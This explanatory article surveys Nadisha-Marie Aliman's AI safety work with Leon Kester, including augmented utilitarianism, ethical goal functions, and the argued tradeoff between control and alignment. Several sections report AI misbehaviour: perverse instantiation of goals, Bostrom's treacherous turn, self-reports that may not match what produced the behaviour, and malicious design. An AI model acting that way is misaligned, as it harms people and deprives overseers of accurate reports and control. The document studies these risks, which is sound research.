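# Nadisha-Marie Aliman: AI safety research at Utrecht University and with TNO

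## Who is Nadisha-Marie Aliman, and with whom did the research take shape?

Nadisha-Marie Aliman is a computer scientist and philosopher who works on AI safety, the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Aliman wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at Utrecht University and co-wrote most of the related papers with Leon Kester of the Dutch research organisation TNO. Their main idea is augmented utilitarianism, a framework for putting human ethical judgements into a form that a machine can use. Other papers cover the tension between controlling an AI system and giving it good values, using virtual reality to try out moral judgements, and the harm that deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real recordings, images or texts) can do to science and public knowledge.

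### Training and first papers

Aliman's website lists three degrees. The first was a bachelor's in computational linguistics, the processing of human language by computer, at Saarland University from 2014 to 2017. Computer science was the supplementary subject and included modules on security and privacy. Aliman then took a master's in computational linguistics at the University of Stuttgart (2017–2018), specialising in cognitive science and applied language processing, with a focus on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that an attacker designs to make a trained system go wrong. The doctorate in computer science at Utrecht followed in 2019 and 2020.

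The security training influenced the later work. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) assume that an attacker will probe an AI system's ethics. If the designers have left out something that matters to human moral judgement, such as emotion, the attacker can construct a case that exploits the omission and makes the system rate as ethical what most people would find wrong.

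Aliman was publishing before the doctorate began. The earliest paper listed in *Nadisha-Marie Aliman*, an entry in the computer science publication database dblp, dates from 2017. Aliman wrote it alone, and it appeared at the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can solve problems across most domains at a human level or above. A year earlier, Pistono and Yampolskiy had proposed that safety researchers study AI built with malicious intent, and Aliman extended the proposal to malicious mergers of human and machine. Aliman's first paper with Kester appeared at the same conference in 2018, so the two began working together before the Utrecht thesis.

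### Supervisors, co-authors and TNO

Utrecht University's *PhD defence* announcement lists Peter Werkhoven and Judith Masthoff as the supervisors. Kester has no formal role there, which is a little surprising because Kester co-wrote all but the first of the twelve conference and workshop papers that dblp lists for Aliman. Masthoff co-wrote none of the twelve.

According to TNO's *Peter Werkhoven* page, Werkhoven is TNO's chief scientist and a professor of multimodal interaction in virtual environments at Utrecht. Much of Werkhoven's research concerns how people perceive and act in simulated worlds, for instance how to make somebody feel a virtual arm as their own. Werkhoven also studies how to instruct autonomous systems while keeping them in line with human values. Werkhoven combined these interests in a short 2019 paper with Aliman and Kester on XR, the umbrella term for virtual and augmented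 reality, as an aid to augmented utilitarianism.

TNO is the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, established by Dutch law in 1932. Werkhoven says in Computer Weekly's *AI in the Netherlands* that its job is to spot promising academic research and develop it until industry and government can use it. Kester, who has a doctorate in nuclear physics, works there on the design of AI systems.

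Aliman's connection to TNO is through co-authorship. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists Aliman at Utrecht University and Kester at TNO in The Hague. *Moral programming*, a book chapter by Aliman and Kester published in 2022, two years after the thesis, lists the same institutions and places Aliman in Utrecht's Department of Information and Computing Sciences. Aliman's website lists no TNO post and files part of the later writing under "Independent Scientist & Philosopher".

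Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO's defence and security branch used the ideas in a proposal for governing military AI, published in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, which cites three of the joint papers. Kester is one of the proposal's five authors, so this is not an outside endorsement, but it brought the work to a military readership that conference papers on AGI would hardly reach.

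The other recurring co-author is Roman Yampolskiy, who directs the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, according to the World Economic Forum's *Roman V. Yampolskiy* page. He commented on a draft of Aliman's 2017 paper, and in 2019 he wrote with Aliman, Kester and Werkhoven about how to divide responsibility for an AI system's ethics between the people who set its goals and the people who build it. The largest group formed in 2020, when Aliman, Elands and six others, including Wolfgang Hürst of Utrecht and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, wrote *Error-correction for AI safety*. They were trying to give researchers from different fields a common vocabulary for AI risks.

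### Main publications

Eight of Aliman's twelve papers in dblp date from the two doctoral years. The dblp record ends in 2022, while Utrecht University's research portal continues to May 2025. Another bibliography, *Nadisha-Marie Aliman*, adds an article on ethical frameworks for automated vehicles, which the journal *AI and Ethics* published in December 2025. In the venue column, AIVR is the IEEE conference on artificial intelligence and virtual reality, and IJCAI is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which hosts a workshop on AI safety.

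| Year | Title | Co-authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Malevolent Cyborgization | none | AGI conference |
| 2018 | Hybrid Strategies Towards Safe "Self-Aware" Superintelligent Systems | Kester | AGI conference |
| 2019 | Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations | Kester | *Delphi* (journal) |
| 2019 | Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety | Kester | AGI conference |
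| 2019 | Orthogonality-Based Disentanglement of Responsibilities for Ethical Intelligent Systems | Kester, Werkhoven, Yampolskiy | AGI conference |
| 2019 | Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment | Kester | IJCAI workshop |
| 2019 | Extending Socio-Technological Reality for Ethics in Artificial Intelligent Systems | Kester | AIVR |
| 2019 | XR for Augmented Utilitarianism | Kester, Werkhoven | AIVR |
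| 2020 | Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety | none | Doctoral thesis, Utrecht |
| 2020 | Error-Correction for AI Safety | Elands, Hürst, Kester, Thórisson, Werkhoven, Yampolskiy, Ziesche | AGI conference |
| 2020 | Artificial Creativity Augmentation | Kester | AGI conference |
| 2020 | Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses | Kester | AIVR |
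| 2020 | Transdisciplinary AI Observatory | Kester, Yampolskiy | Preprint |
| 2021 | Epistemic Defenses against Scientific and Empirical Adversarial AI Attacks | Kester | IJCAI workshop |
| 2022 | VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security | Kester | AIVR |
| 2022 | Moral programming; Immoral programming | Kester | Chapters in *Moral design and technology* |
| 2024 | Responsible AI Control | none | Conference paper |
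| 2024 | The Deepfake Universe Apocalypse? | Kester | Preprint |
| 2025 | The moral programming of XR | Kester, Wernaart | Chapter in *Moral Design and Green Technology* |

### Value alignment, control and goals that go wrong

Most of these papers address one or both of two problems. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in line with human ethical values. The control problem is the problem of building AI systems that people can direct and that will not harm them. A system can have one property without the other. A machine that carries out every order of a cruel owner is under control but badly aligned, while a machine with excellent values might refuse an order that its owner had every right to give. In her thesis, Aliman goes further and argues that gaining more alignment or control means losing some of the other.

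Aliman and Kester approach both problems through the utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, so that a system can choose the option with the highest one. Actions rarely have certain results, so the standard version takes an average over the possible results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) × U(s′)

Here *a* is an action, *s′* is a state of the world it might bring about, P(s′ | a) is the probability that it does, and U(s′) is the number the utility function gives that state. The system calculates this sum, called the expected utility, for every available action and takes the action with the highest total. Anything the designers leave out of U has no weight in the choice.

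That last property produces what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named perverse instantiation, which means satisfying a goal as literally stated in a way that the people who set it would reject. In Bostrom's example, which Aliman and Kester take up, people give a very capable AI system the goal "Make us smile", and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. Nothing has malfunctioned. If U counts smiles, jokes and good company score fairly well because they make people smile some of the time, but paralysis scores higher because it makes them smile all of the time. The people wanted the amusement or contentment that normally lies behind a smile, but the goal they wrote down mentioned only the smile.

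Making the inner state itself the goal does not solve the problem either. In Bostrom's example, a system told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. In Yampolskiy's bleaker example, the system kills everybody, since "all people are happy" is true when there are no people left.

Aliman and Kester argue that even a machine clever enough to do this may not know what people meant, because skill at solving problems does not automatically bring the contextual knowledge needed to read a human goal correctly. They borrow the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a short phrase for a complex value carries its usual meaning only inside human culture. They also agree with Goertzel that perverse instantiation is not a general truth about intelligent machines. In their view, the trouble starts with the way people write utility functions, so people can repair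 it.

### The ethical goal function

The idea of having society write the function originated at TNO and Utrecht before Aliman's doctorate. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) presented it in *Telling autonomous systems what to do* at a cognitive ergonomics conference in Utrecht that September. Their starting point is that a designer cannot write a procedure for every failure and surprise, because the number of combinations of situation and action grows too quickly. A machine that distinguishes only twenty yes-or-no features of its surroundings faces over a million possible situations and needs a suitable action for each.

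Werkhoven and colleagues therefore want machines to be "self-aware" in the limited sense that they can assess their own performance and manage themselves when the unexpected happens. People would supply a goal function rather than prescribe actions. This function covers rules, norms, constraints and moral values, and assigns a utility to every possible outcome. The machine would also need to understand human behaviour well enough to explain what it is doing and to agree on joint goals.

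Elands and colleagues explain the goal function with a self-driving car that has to take a passenger from one place to another. Travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety are all goals that affect how it should drive, and each gets a weight. In a simplified example with only speed and safety, and invented scores between 0 and 1, a motorway scores 0.9 for speed and 0.6 for safety, and a back road scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, the motorway wins by 0.81 to 0.62. If the weights are swapped, the back road wins by 0.78 to 0.69. Only the weights changed, so whoever sets them has made the ethical decision.

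An ethical goal function is a utility function that a society or its representatives write explicitly to tell an AI system what to aim for. Aliman and Kester credit the concept to both the 2018 paper and their own work. They add that the function should be cardinal, so that its numbers show how much better one option is than another, not just which comes first. They contrast it with the more common approach in AI research, in which a system learns human values from feedback or observed behaviour. They argue that neuroscience and psychology already hold a good deal of knowledge about moral judgement, and that designers who write the values down could use it directly instead of having a machine rediscover it from ambiguous examples.

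Elands and colleagues also give political reasons, in the context of military operations. The legislature would write the ethical goals, and a commander would then write a mission goal function that must comply with them. The system would propose the best-scoring course of action and explain it, and the commander could approve or veto it. Anyone who overrides a plan that follows from the goal function might have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. Because the ethical goals are explicit, a state could publish them for courts and campaigning organisations to inspect. The goals could also be revised without rebuilding the software that pursues them.

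They compare this with building the rules of engagement into the machine. Rules are easy to read and it is usually clear when somebody has broken one, but no list covers every situation and rules sometimes conflict. Elands and colleagues are willing to combine the two methods by hard-coding a few red lines, even though this sometimes makes the plan less useful. The design existed only on paper, and the team wrote that its claims still needed scientific validation. As a first step towards testing such functions, the team planned experiments on how people make choices.

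An explicit goal function does not by itself prevent perverse instantiation. "Make us smile" is an explicit goal too, and a legislature can write a bad goal as easily as an engineer can. In the 2018 version, the function rates outcomes, as U(s′) does in the formula above. The wording had changed by the time of the military proposal, where the mission goal function gives a value to every possible *transition* of the world. Elands and colleagues cite Aliman and Kester's paper on augmented utilitarianism for this idea.

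## How did Aliman and Kester propose to tell an AI what to value?

Aliman and Kester presented augmented utilitarianism (AU), a framework for writing ethical goal functions, at the 2019 AGI conference in Shenzhen. Its core is rating whole transitions. They started from goals that go wrong, such as "Make us smile", and asked what kind of mistake the people who wrote them had made.

### Two mistakes in writing a goal

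One mistake is to specify the goal badly. People who ask for smiles or happiness usually want something broader, which psychologists have ways of measuring. Aliman and Kester give the example of PERMA, which divides well-being into five parts: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person with a paralysed smile or an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre is unlikely to do well on all five. The same is true of the victims in another of Yampolskiy's examples, where the system makes everybody happy by forced lobotomy.

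Even a better measure does not rule out every bad plan. Given the goal "Make all people flourish", a system could still kill all people, because then there would be no one who isn't flourishing. Or it could carry out a secret genocide until the few people left in later generations, who know nothing about it, all flourish.

Aliman and Kester call this mistake the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. The people who write the utility function rate the future as though they were watching it from outside. They count the well-being of whoever is alive at the end but leave out their own reaction to how the world got there. When they see the machine's plan, they have that reaction and call the plan perverse. Aliman and Kester propose including the reaction in the function.

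The empty-world example hardly needs such a large remedy. It depends on the word "all", and asking for the greatest *total* of flourishing would block it, because that total is zero in an empty world. The genocide example makes a better case for the remedy. Suppose nine people score 5 for well-being and one scores 9. Killing the nine raises the average from 5.4 to 9, so a system that maximises the average would do it. A system that maximises the total would not, because the total would fall from 54 to 9, unless later generations eventually made up the loss. Most people would object even in that case, but a final count of well-being would not reflect their objection.

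### The five additions

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, judged an action by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness. Aliman and Kester add five things to this.

They call the first addition scientific grounding, which means that society replaces "happiness" with a goal that scientists can measure. Their example is well-being, but a society could choose another.

Aliman and Kester add mental-state-dependency to address the perspectival fallacy. It makes the value of an event depend on the mental state people enter when they imagine all of it, from starting point through action to outcome. Aliman and Kester cite economic research on "procedural utility", which found that people care how a result came about as well as what it is. They also cite the Moral Machine experiment, a study of dilemmas involving self-driving cars, which found "substantial cultural variations"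 in moral preferences. They therefore expect different societies to write different functions.

Debiasing is meant to address how poorly people predict their own future feelings. Someone asked to rate a future city can only guess what living there would be like, so Aliman and Kester want people to try it in virtual or augmented reality before rating it.

Self-reflexivity means that the framework applies to itself. Society revises its goal functions at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, and may even replace the final goal. Aliman and Kester call this cycle the socio-technological feedback loop.

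The last addition combines perspectives from older ethical theories. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent, deontological ethics on the action and consequentialism on the outcome. AU considers all three, along with the "experiencer", the person who makes the judgement.

Aliman and Kester call the result non-normative, meaning that it does not prescribe what anyone ought to do. It describes what a society should want an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility, as the society itself defines utility. Their motive is technical: a machine with a utility function needs numerical values, and AU is a procedure for getting them.

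The label describes the content of the values better than it describes the procedure. Someone still has to make ethical decisions that no measurement can settle: who belongs to the society, how to combine conflicting judgements, and which influences on a judgement are biases to remove.

### Future populations and Arrhenius's theorem

Aliman and Kester claim a further advantage in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures containing different numbers of people. In their example, one policy leads to population A, about 10 billion people who live very well, and another leads to population Z, about 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Z has a thousand times as many people, so it ranks higher whenever a life there has more than a thousandth of the welfare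 of a life in A. Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy every one of a certain set of ethical conditions, so any alternative to total utilitarianism also violates at least one of them.

Aliman and Kester reply that the theorem does not apply to rankings that take into account the mental states of the people doing the ranking. They imagine a present-day population, Z₀, as large and as badly off as Z. Its members might find the move to A repugnant, because reducing the population from 10,000 billion to 10 billion could involve a genocide.

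This mostly replaces the question rather than answering it. Arrhenius's theorem concerns which population is better, regardless of who is judging, while AU concerns which change a particular society would approve from its current situation. That may be all an engineer needs, since a machine always acts from some actual starting point.

The theorem also applies in a narrower form. If the society, its starting point and the action are all fixed, the scores rank the populations that might result. If these include the populations used in Arrhenius's proof, the ranking must break at least one of the theorem's conditions. This is compatible with AU, which is meant to record people's judgements and does not require them to meet the conditions. But people's intuitions still conflict, and the machine will act on whichever side the scores support.

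People who are not yet born have no mental states to measure, so AU protects them only as far as living people care about them. That probably rules out a genocide, but it may not rule out slow damage that nobody alive will notice. Regular revision gives later generations a say once they exist, and a society could include sustainability among the things it measures, but neither helps much if the damage is irreversible.

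### From U(s′) to a function with a person in it

The conference paper has no equations, but Aliman and Kester supplied them the same year in *Requisite Variety*. The title comes from W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The law holds that "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it meets. For example, a goalkeeper needs to be able to dive both left and right to save shots on either side.

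In the same way, a utility function has to reflect the differences that matter to human moral judgement. An accident and a murder may both leave the world in the same final state, with one person dead. If the function takes only that final state as input, U(s′) must give both events the same number, and an attacker can exploit this. Under the law, having enough inputs is necessary but does not guarantee success. Aliman and Kester accept that an attacker could still deceive the system's sensors even if the function were good.

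To find out which inputs matter, they use the theory of dyadic morality, by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to this theory, people judge an act by comparing it with a rough mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient (the one acted upon). The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. In one of Schein and Gray's studies, the faster people described an act as immoral, the faster they tended to class it as harmful. The theory allows for disagreement, because culture affects what people perceive as harm. It also allows for moral views to change, because discussion can make a group see more harm in an act over time.

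Aliman and Kester conclude that a function needs information about the agent, the action, the patient and the person judging. They therefore replace U(s′) with

U_x(s, a, s′)

where *s* is the starting state, *a* the action, *s′* the resulting state and *x* the person who rates the event. Strictly, time belongs in the formula as well, but they leave it out on the assumption that regular updates will catch changes in moral opinion.

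Part of this is only a change in notation. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, already uses reward functions that depend on *s*, *a* and *s′*. A programmer could also keep U(s′) and record the history in the final state, so that "dead by murder" and "dead by accident" were different outcomes. With the longer formula, designers at least have to supply the history. The *x* is a more substantial change, because two people can now give different numbers to identically described events.

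Equation 1 in the paper shows where the number comes from. Written out in two steps, it starts with the person's mental state, M:

M = m_x(event, B_x, P_x, E_x)

The second step turns that state into the rating:

U_x(s, a, s′) = v_x(M)

The event is the whole transition, from starting state through action to result. B_x stands for signals from the body, which people experience as feeling good or bad, calm or stirred up. P_x is past experience, and E_x is what the senses take in from the surroundings. The function m_x combines all of these with the event. Aliman and Kester specify only that v_x should have a scientific basis and that the person chooses it.

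They include the body because, according to the neuroscience they follow, feeling is part of every moral judgement. That may well be true of people, but it is less clear that a machine should inherit all of feeling's influence. A person may rate the same event lower after a bad night's sleep. Someone whose brother died in a crash may rate fast driving very harshly, and it is hard to say whether grief has distorted that judgement or informed it. AU is meant to remove biases, but nothing in equation 1 separates a bias from a proper part of the judgement.

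### Adding people up

Nobody could collect such a rating for every possible event, and Aliman and Kester call equation 1 naive for that reason. As a practical substitute, people rate measurable factors. A society first agrees how it will later check whether the function worked, for instance by tracking public satisfaction with the AI system. It also agrees on a list of factors that may count. Each person then builds a personal function from that list, and equation 2 adds the personal functions together:

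U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ × fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a cluster of related measurements. The form function fᵢⁿ describes how person *n* values changes in that cluster, for example linearly or along a curve that flattens once things are good enough. The weight wᵢⁿ is the importance that person *n* gives the cluster, and each person's weights add up to 1. The inner sum gives one person's score, and the outer sum adds the scores of all participants. Aliman and Kester compare this to voting, with each person distributing a vote across the factors.

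As an example with invented numbers, suppose three people have to share a self-driving car. A slow drive scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for travel time, and a fast drive scores 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for travel time. The form functions leave these scores unchanged.

| Person | Weight on safety | Weight on travel time | Slow drive | Fast drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
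| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Total | | | 1.86 | 2.22 |

The fast drive wins even though the first person prefers the slow one. The result depends on how strong each preference is as well as how many people hold it. The third person favours the fast drive by 0.42, twice the margin by which the first favours the slow one. If the third person adopts the first one's weights, the totals become 2.28 for slow and 2.01 for fast, and the slow drive wins.

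Adding people's scores together assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. The weights must add up to 1, but Aliman and Kester set no common range for the form functions. If the third person keeps the original weights and the first person picks a form function that triples every score, the totals become 3.54 for slow and 3.48 for fast. The slow drive now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about safety or time. A common range would prevent this, but it would treat everyone's stake as equal, even when one person is a passenger with brittle bones and another is a commuter who would save four minutes.

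The same difficulty can arise within one person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect values that may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A person may be unable to say how many minutes of travel time are worth a given loss of privacy, but equation 2 requires a number. The paper proposes instead to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in it.

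Aliman and Kester defend the function as an approximation that society will keep correcting. People don't need to agree on their values, only on the list of factors, the method of adding and the final check. Laws and norms can also constrain the function. In the car example, a speed limit could rule out the fast drive before anybody adds anything. Such constraints protect minorities from being outweighed in the total in cases lawmakers foresee. Where a full vote is impractical, a panel of experts, for example from the legislature, could write a function meant to imitate one.

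They also hope that the disagreements will shrink. If everybody had a high level of well-being, people's bodies, surroundings and memories would become more alike, and so might their moral judgements. Aliman and Kester would like this to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The car example gives reason for some caution, because the winning total rose from 2.22 to 2.28 when the third person adopted the first person's view, though neither drive had become safer or quicker. Officials who judged a system by its total could raise it by changing people's opinions.

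### Testing a goal function in virtual reality

Before anybody puts a system to work, Aliman and Kester want people to experience some of the events it might bring about. Films and immersive audio stories would do at first, with virtual and augmented reality later. Researchers would measure how pleasant or unpleasant each moment feels, and equation 3 adds up the results:

U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, from t₀ to T

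Iₙ(t) is how good or bad person *n* feels at time *t*, and the simulation runs from t₀ to T. The integral adds up that feeling over the whole simulation, and the sum adds together the totals for each person. AS stands for "artificially simulated". Society makes a second check once the system is in use, applying the measure of success it agreed on at the start.

A pleasant simulation could easily mislead, partly because a duller future can score higher by running longer. Ten minutes at a steady 0.5 gives 5, while five minutes at 0.9 gives only 4.5. Researchers could fix that by making all the sessions equally long. Choosing what to show is harder. A simulation of the secret genocide from the point of view of its happy, uninformed survivors would score very well. The score can reflect the genocide only if the simulation includes it, so the simulation's makers must already know which parts of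 the story matter morally.

Equation 3 also measures only pleasantness. In the AGI paper, Aliman and Kester quote the psychologists Ed Diener and Robert Biswas-Diener, who say that people need to be happy "for the right reasons", but a running total of good feeling cannot show whether the reasons are right. Aliman and Kester also hope that immersive technology will make people more empathetic. If it does, the test changes the judgements it is supposed to measure.

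Aliman and Kester make modest claims for the test, describing the simulated feeling as a possible ingredient of future well-being and proposing to simulate only selected events. Neither of these 2019 papers reports an experiment, and *Requisite Variety* lists first experimental studies as future work.

Aliman and Kester wrote "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" with Werkhoven. The three-page paper appears in the proceedings of IEEE's AIVR conference in San Diego (IEEE, 2019), under a workshop on ethics in augmented and extended reality. It directly follows an eight-page paper by Aliman and Kester on extending "socio-technological reality" for AI ethics.

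### The 2022 restatement

In the later book chapter "Moral programming", Aliman and Kester present AU as a way to control present-day AI systems, which they describe as tools. They warn readers not to confuse it with utilitarianism. AU is now a "scaffold left blank" with places for four kinds of information: perceiver, agent, action and patient. Users or society can fill in as many of these as they like, using any ethical framework. The result can be a utility function, a set of rules or a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts).

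AU also now draws on a broader range of psychology. Alongside dyadic morality, it includes theories that do not reduce moral judgement to harm, one of which treats judging an act wrong as similar to any other kind of categorisation. This makes AU less dependent on Schein and Gray's theory being right. It also means that AU rules out fewer moral views, and a framework that can accommodate almost any moral view gives little guidance about which one to use.

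Aliman and Kester want AU to flag formal inconsistencies, and they reject classical utilitarian functions for high-stakes AI because of the impossibility theorems. The AI researcher Peter Eckersley proposed instead building moral uncertainty into the function, so that the machine does not have to rank every pair of outcomes. Aliman and Kester accept this if the machine then asks a person to decide. They object to letting it choose at random, because a person facing a hard choice might think of a new option and, in their view, present-day AI cannot.

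Aliman and Kester also give a new argument for regular revision. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all knowledge is fallible, and they apply this to morality. A society can never prove that its starting values are right, so it should choose reasonable ones and build the system so that people can change them. A fixed function would also miss the new values and options that people invent over time. In a public deployment, the legislature, the organisation using the system and the system itself form the loop. The system explains its choices by showing what would have happened under other courses of action, and courts could later use those records. The chapter reports no experiment either.

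### Reception

Independent assessments of augmented utilitarianism are hard to find. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a Delft doctoral thesis on the meaningful control of AI, opens with a survey of ways to give machines human values. The survey covers designing with values in mind and inferring goals from behaviour, but not augmented utilitarianism.

Two of Kuilman's arguments still matter for AU. One is that designers cannot know in advance everything that will be relevant, while AU needs a list of relevant factors before anybody can vote on them. Kuilman proposes continually revising the design and letting people contest it, which is close to the feedback loop.

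Kuilman's other argument is that a technology in wide use becomes hard to remove and changes how people see the alternatives, including the moral ones. This is more of a problem for AU, which relies on people to notice when a goal function has gone wrong. If years of living with the system have changed their idea of what is normal, they may approve the function at each revision because they no longer see what is wrong with it.

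## Can an AI be both controllable and aligned? The joint papers and the dissertation

An ethical goal function is useful only if the machine follows it and people can still change it. Aliman worked on both requirements between 2018 and 2020, first with Kester and then in larger groups. The early papers treat control and value alignment as compatible engineering tasks. By 2020, Aliman and seven co-authors had concluded that increasing one reduces the other.

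### A machine that reports on itself

Aliman and Kester's first joint paper, from 2018, is about "self-aware" AGI. As in Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx's 2018 paper on goal functions, "self-aware" means that a system assesses its own performance and manages itself, not that it is conscious. The system must also report its findings and decisions to designated people. For instance, a delivery robot with a worn wheel might detect that it was running late, switch to a flatter route and tell its operator why.

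Aliman and Kester list seven benefits: transparency, explainability, trustworthiness, controllability, fast adaptation, lower costs and room for extensions. Most of these depend on the reports. If people can see what the system learned about itself and why it acted, they can trace its errors and step in sooner. But Aliman and Kester assume the reports are accurate. A system could give a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced its behaviour, as people sometimes do, and an operator who believed it might check less carefully than before.

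Some of their other safeguards don't rely on the system's own account. Developers would assume from the start that somebody will attack the system. An outside "red team" (in computer security, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) would regularly put the finished AGI in unfamiliar situations to see whether it acts unethically. The team might also trick the developers into revealing their own blind spots. A separate automatic test would measure the system's cognitive ability and trigger an alarm if it increased unusually fast.

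Aliman and Kester think the developers need improving too, because people are biased and often don't know which values they want to encode. They suggest training against bias, and later perhaps brain stimulation, drugs or brain-computer interfaces. The AGI could even teach its developers by giving them feedback in games. That is somewhat circular, since the developers would learn moral judgement from the system whose morals they are supposed to judge.

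Aliman and Kester admit that self-awareness is "far from representing a panacea", because it does not solve the alignment problem. Bostrom's smile-maximising machine could assess perfectly how well it was achieving its goal, and do very well by that measure, but the goal would still be a bad one.

### Who answers for the machine

A machine can fail because its goal is bad or because it pursues a good goal badly. In *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019), Aliman, Kester and colleagues separate these faults so that different people can be held responsible for each. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Here one axis is the system's ability to solve problems and the other is its ethical ability, which depends on human values that people have encoded as numbers. Bostrom had already argued that almost any level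 of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Society or its representatives are responsible for the ethical goal function, and the developers are responsible for the system's ability to carry it out. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. If the sensors missed the pedestrian, the manufacturer has to explain why. If the car detected the danger but kept its speed because the goal function gave too little weight to safety, the people who wrote the function have to explain that weighting. The paper gives a "self-aware" system, which could reliably stick to goals that other people had set, as an example of a machine that suits this arrangement.

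In practice the axes are not fully independent. Lawmakers can give weight to a pedestrian's age only if the car can estimate it, so engineers partly decide what the ethical function can contain. A court might also struggle to tell whether lawmakers chose the wrong weight or the car misjudged the risk.

The arrangement also needs public bodies that can write and revise goals. Aliman, Kester, Werkhoven and the independent researcher Soenke Ziesche connect this need to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals in *Sustainable AI Safety?* (2019). They want the UN goals to inform AI governance and AI to help countries reach them. They stress the goals on education and strong institutions, but accept that nobody can guarantee lasting safety and that the international community's values may change.

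### Type I and Type II systems

In all these proposals, the machine carries out goals that people wrote. In *Error-correction for AI safety*, Aliman and colleagues consider what would change if a machine could think up its own explanations.

They call such a machine a Type II system. It can form hypotheses about what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what it could have done itself. Every other system is Type I. Aliman's thesis defines Type II systems as those that can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge. Human beings are Type II by either definition, and Aliman classed all the AI of 2020 as Type I. The division does not depend on intelligence, so a superintelligent machine could be Type I and a Type II machine could be less intelligent than a person.

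The two definitions match only if forming such hypotheses requires consciousness. Aliman and colleagues follow the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that a system without consciousness could not carry out a thought experiment about its own mind. Many philosophers would dispute this. A machine that formed such hypotheses but had no experiences would be Type II by the working definition and Type I by the thesis definition.

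They classify the risks with an extended version of a taxonomy by Yampolskiy. His taxonomy sorts dangers by their cause and by whether they arise before or after deployment.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| People, on purpose | Ia, IIa: malicious design | Ib, IIb: attacks on the system |
| People, by mistake | Ic, IIc: bad goals or design | Id, IId: misread commands, accidents |
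| Surroundings | Ie, IIe: a system of unknown origin | If, IIf: chance faults, such as a flipped bit |
| The system, on purpose | IIg | IIh |
| The system, by mistake | IIi | IIj |

The last two rows contain no Type I risks, because a system without intentions cannot be malicious. Aliman and colleagues apply this to the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. A Type I system might appear to do this, but they would blame its designers. They worry that people who see a victim look for somebody to blame and may blame the machine instead of its designers. The distinction is more useful to a court than to an engineer, because a system that behaves well in tests and dangerously afterwards is equally hard to detect whether or not it intends anything.

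They agree with Yampolskiy that malicious design is the most important risk. An attacker who builds the system has full access to it, and a small change may be enough to make it harmful. For example, replacing a utility function U with −U would turn a system that tries to prevent deaths into one that tries to cause them.

### Correction instead of prohibition

Nobody can foresee everything a malicious designer might invent, so Aliman and colleagues expect prevention to fail sometimes. They want institutions to respond to errors and attacks as well as try to prevent them, and they reject bans on research. For Type II systems, they suggest setting up international response teams, outlawing attacks on the systems, encrypting the systems' thought processes, and giving them reliable information early in their development. They also recommend granting these systems moral status and personhood,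 partly because a system that people treat well may have less reason to retaliate.

A society can learn only from errors it survives, and Aliman and colleagues themselves say that Type I systems could endanger humanity's existence. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) propose a partial answer, which is to collect real AI failures, imagine how each could plausibly have gone worse, and prepare for the versions in which people would have died. They warn that this method lets researchers learn from disasters that have not happened but cannot predict entirely new threats. A temporary ban on a few kinds of irreversible experiment would be compatible with this method.

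### The AI safety paradox

From the two types of system, Aliman and colleagues derive the AI safety paradox, which holds that control and value alignment are "conjugate requirements". In physics, a particle's position and momentum are conjugate, which means that the more exactly one is fixed, the less exact the other must be. Aliman and colleagues use the word metaphorically and give no equation. Their reasoning comes down to six steps:

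1. Every AI system is either Type I or Type II.
2. A Type II system creates new knowledge and acts on it.
3. Nobody can predict the content of knowledge that does not exist yet.
4. People therefore cannot predict a Type II system's behaviour or control it with a goal function.
5. Full alignment takes an understanding of human morality that a Type I system lacks.
6. Therefore no AI system can be both fully controllable and fully aligned.

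Step 3 comes from Popper. Anybody who could say today what tomorrow's discovery will be would already have made the discovery.

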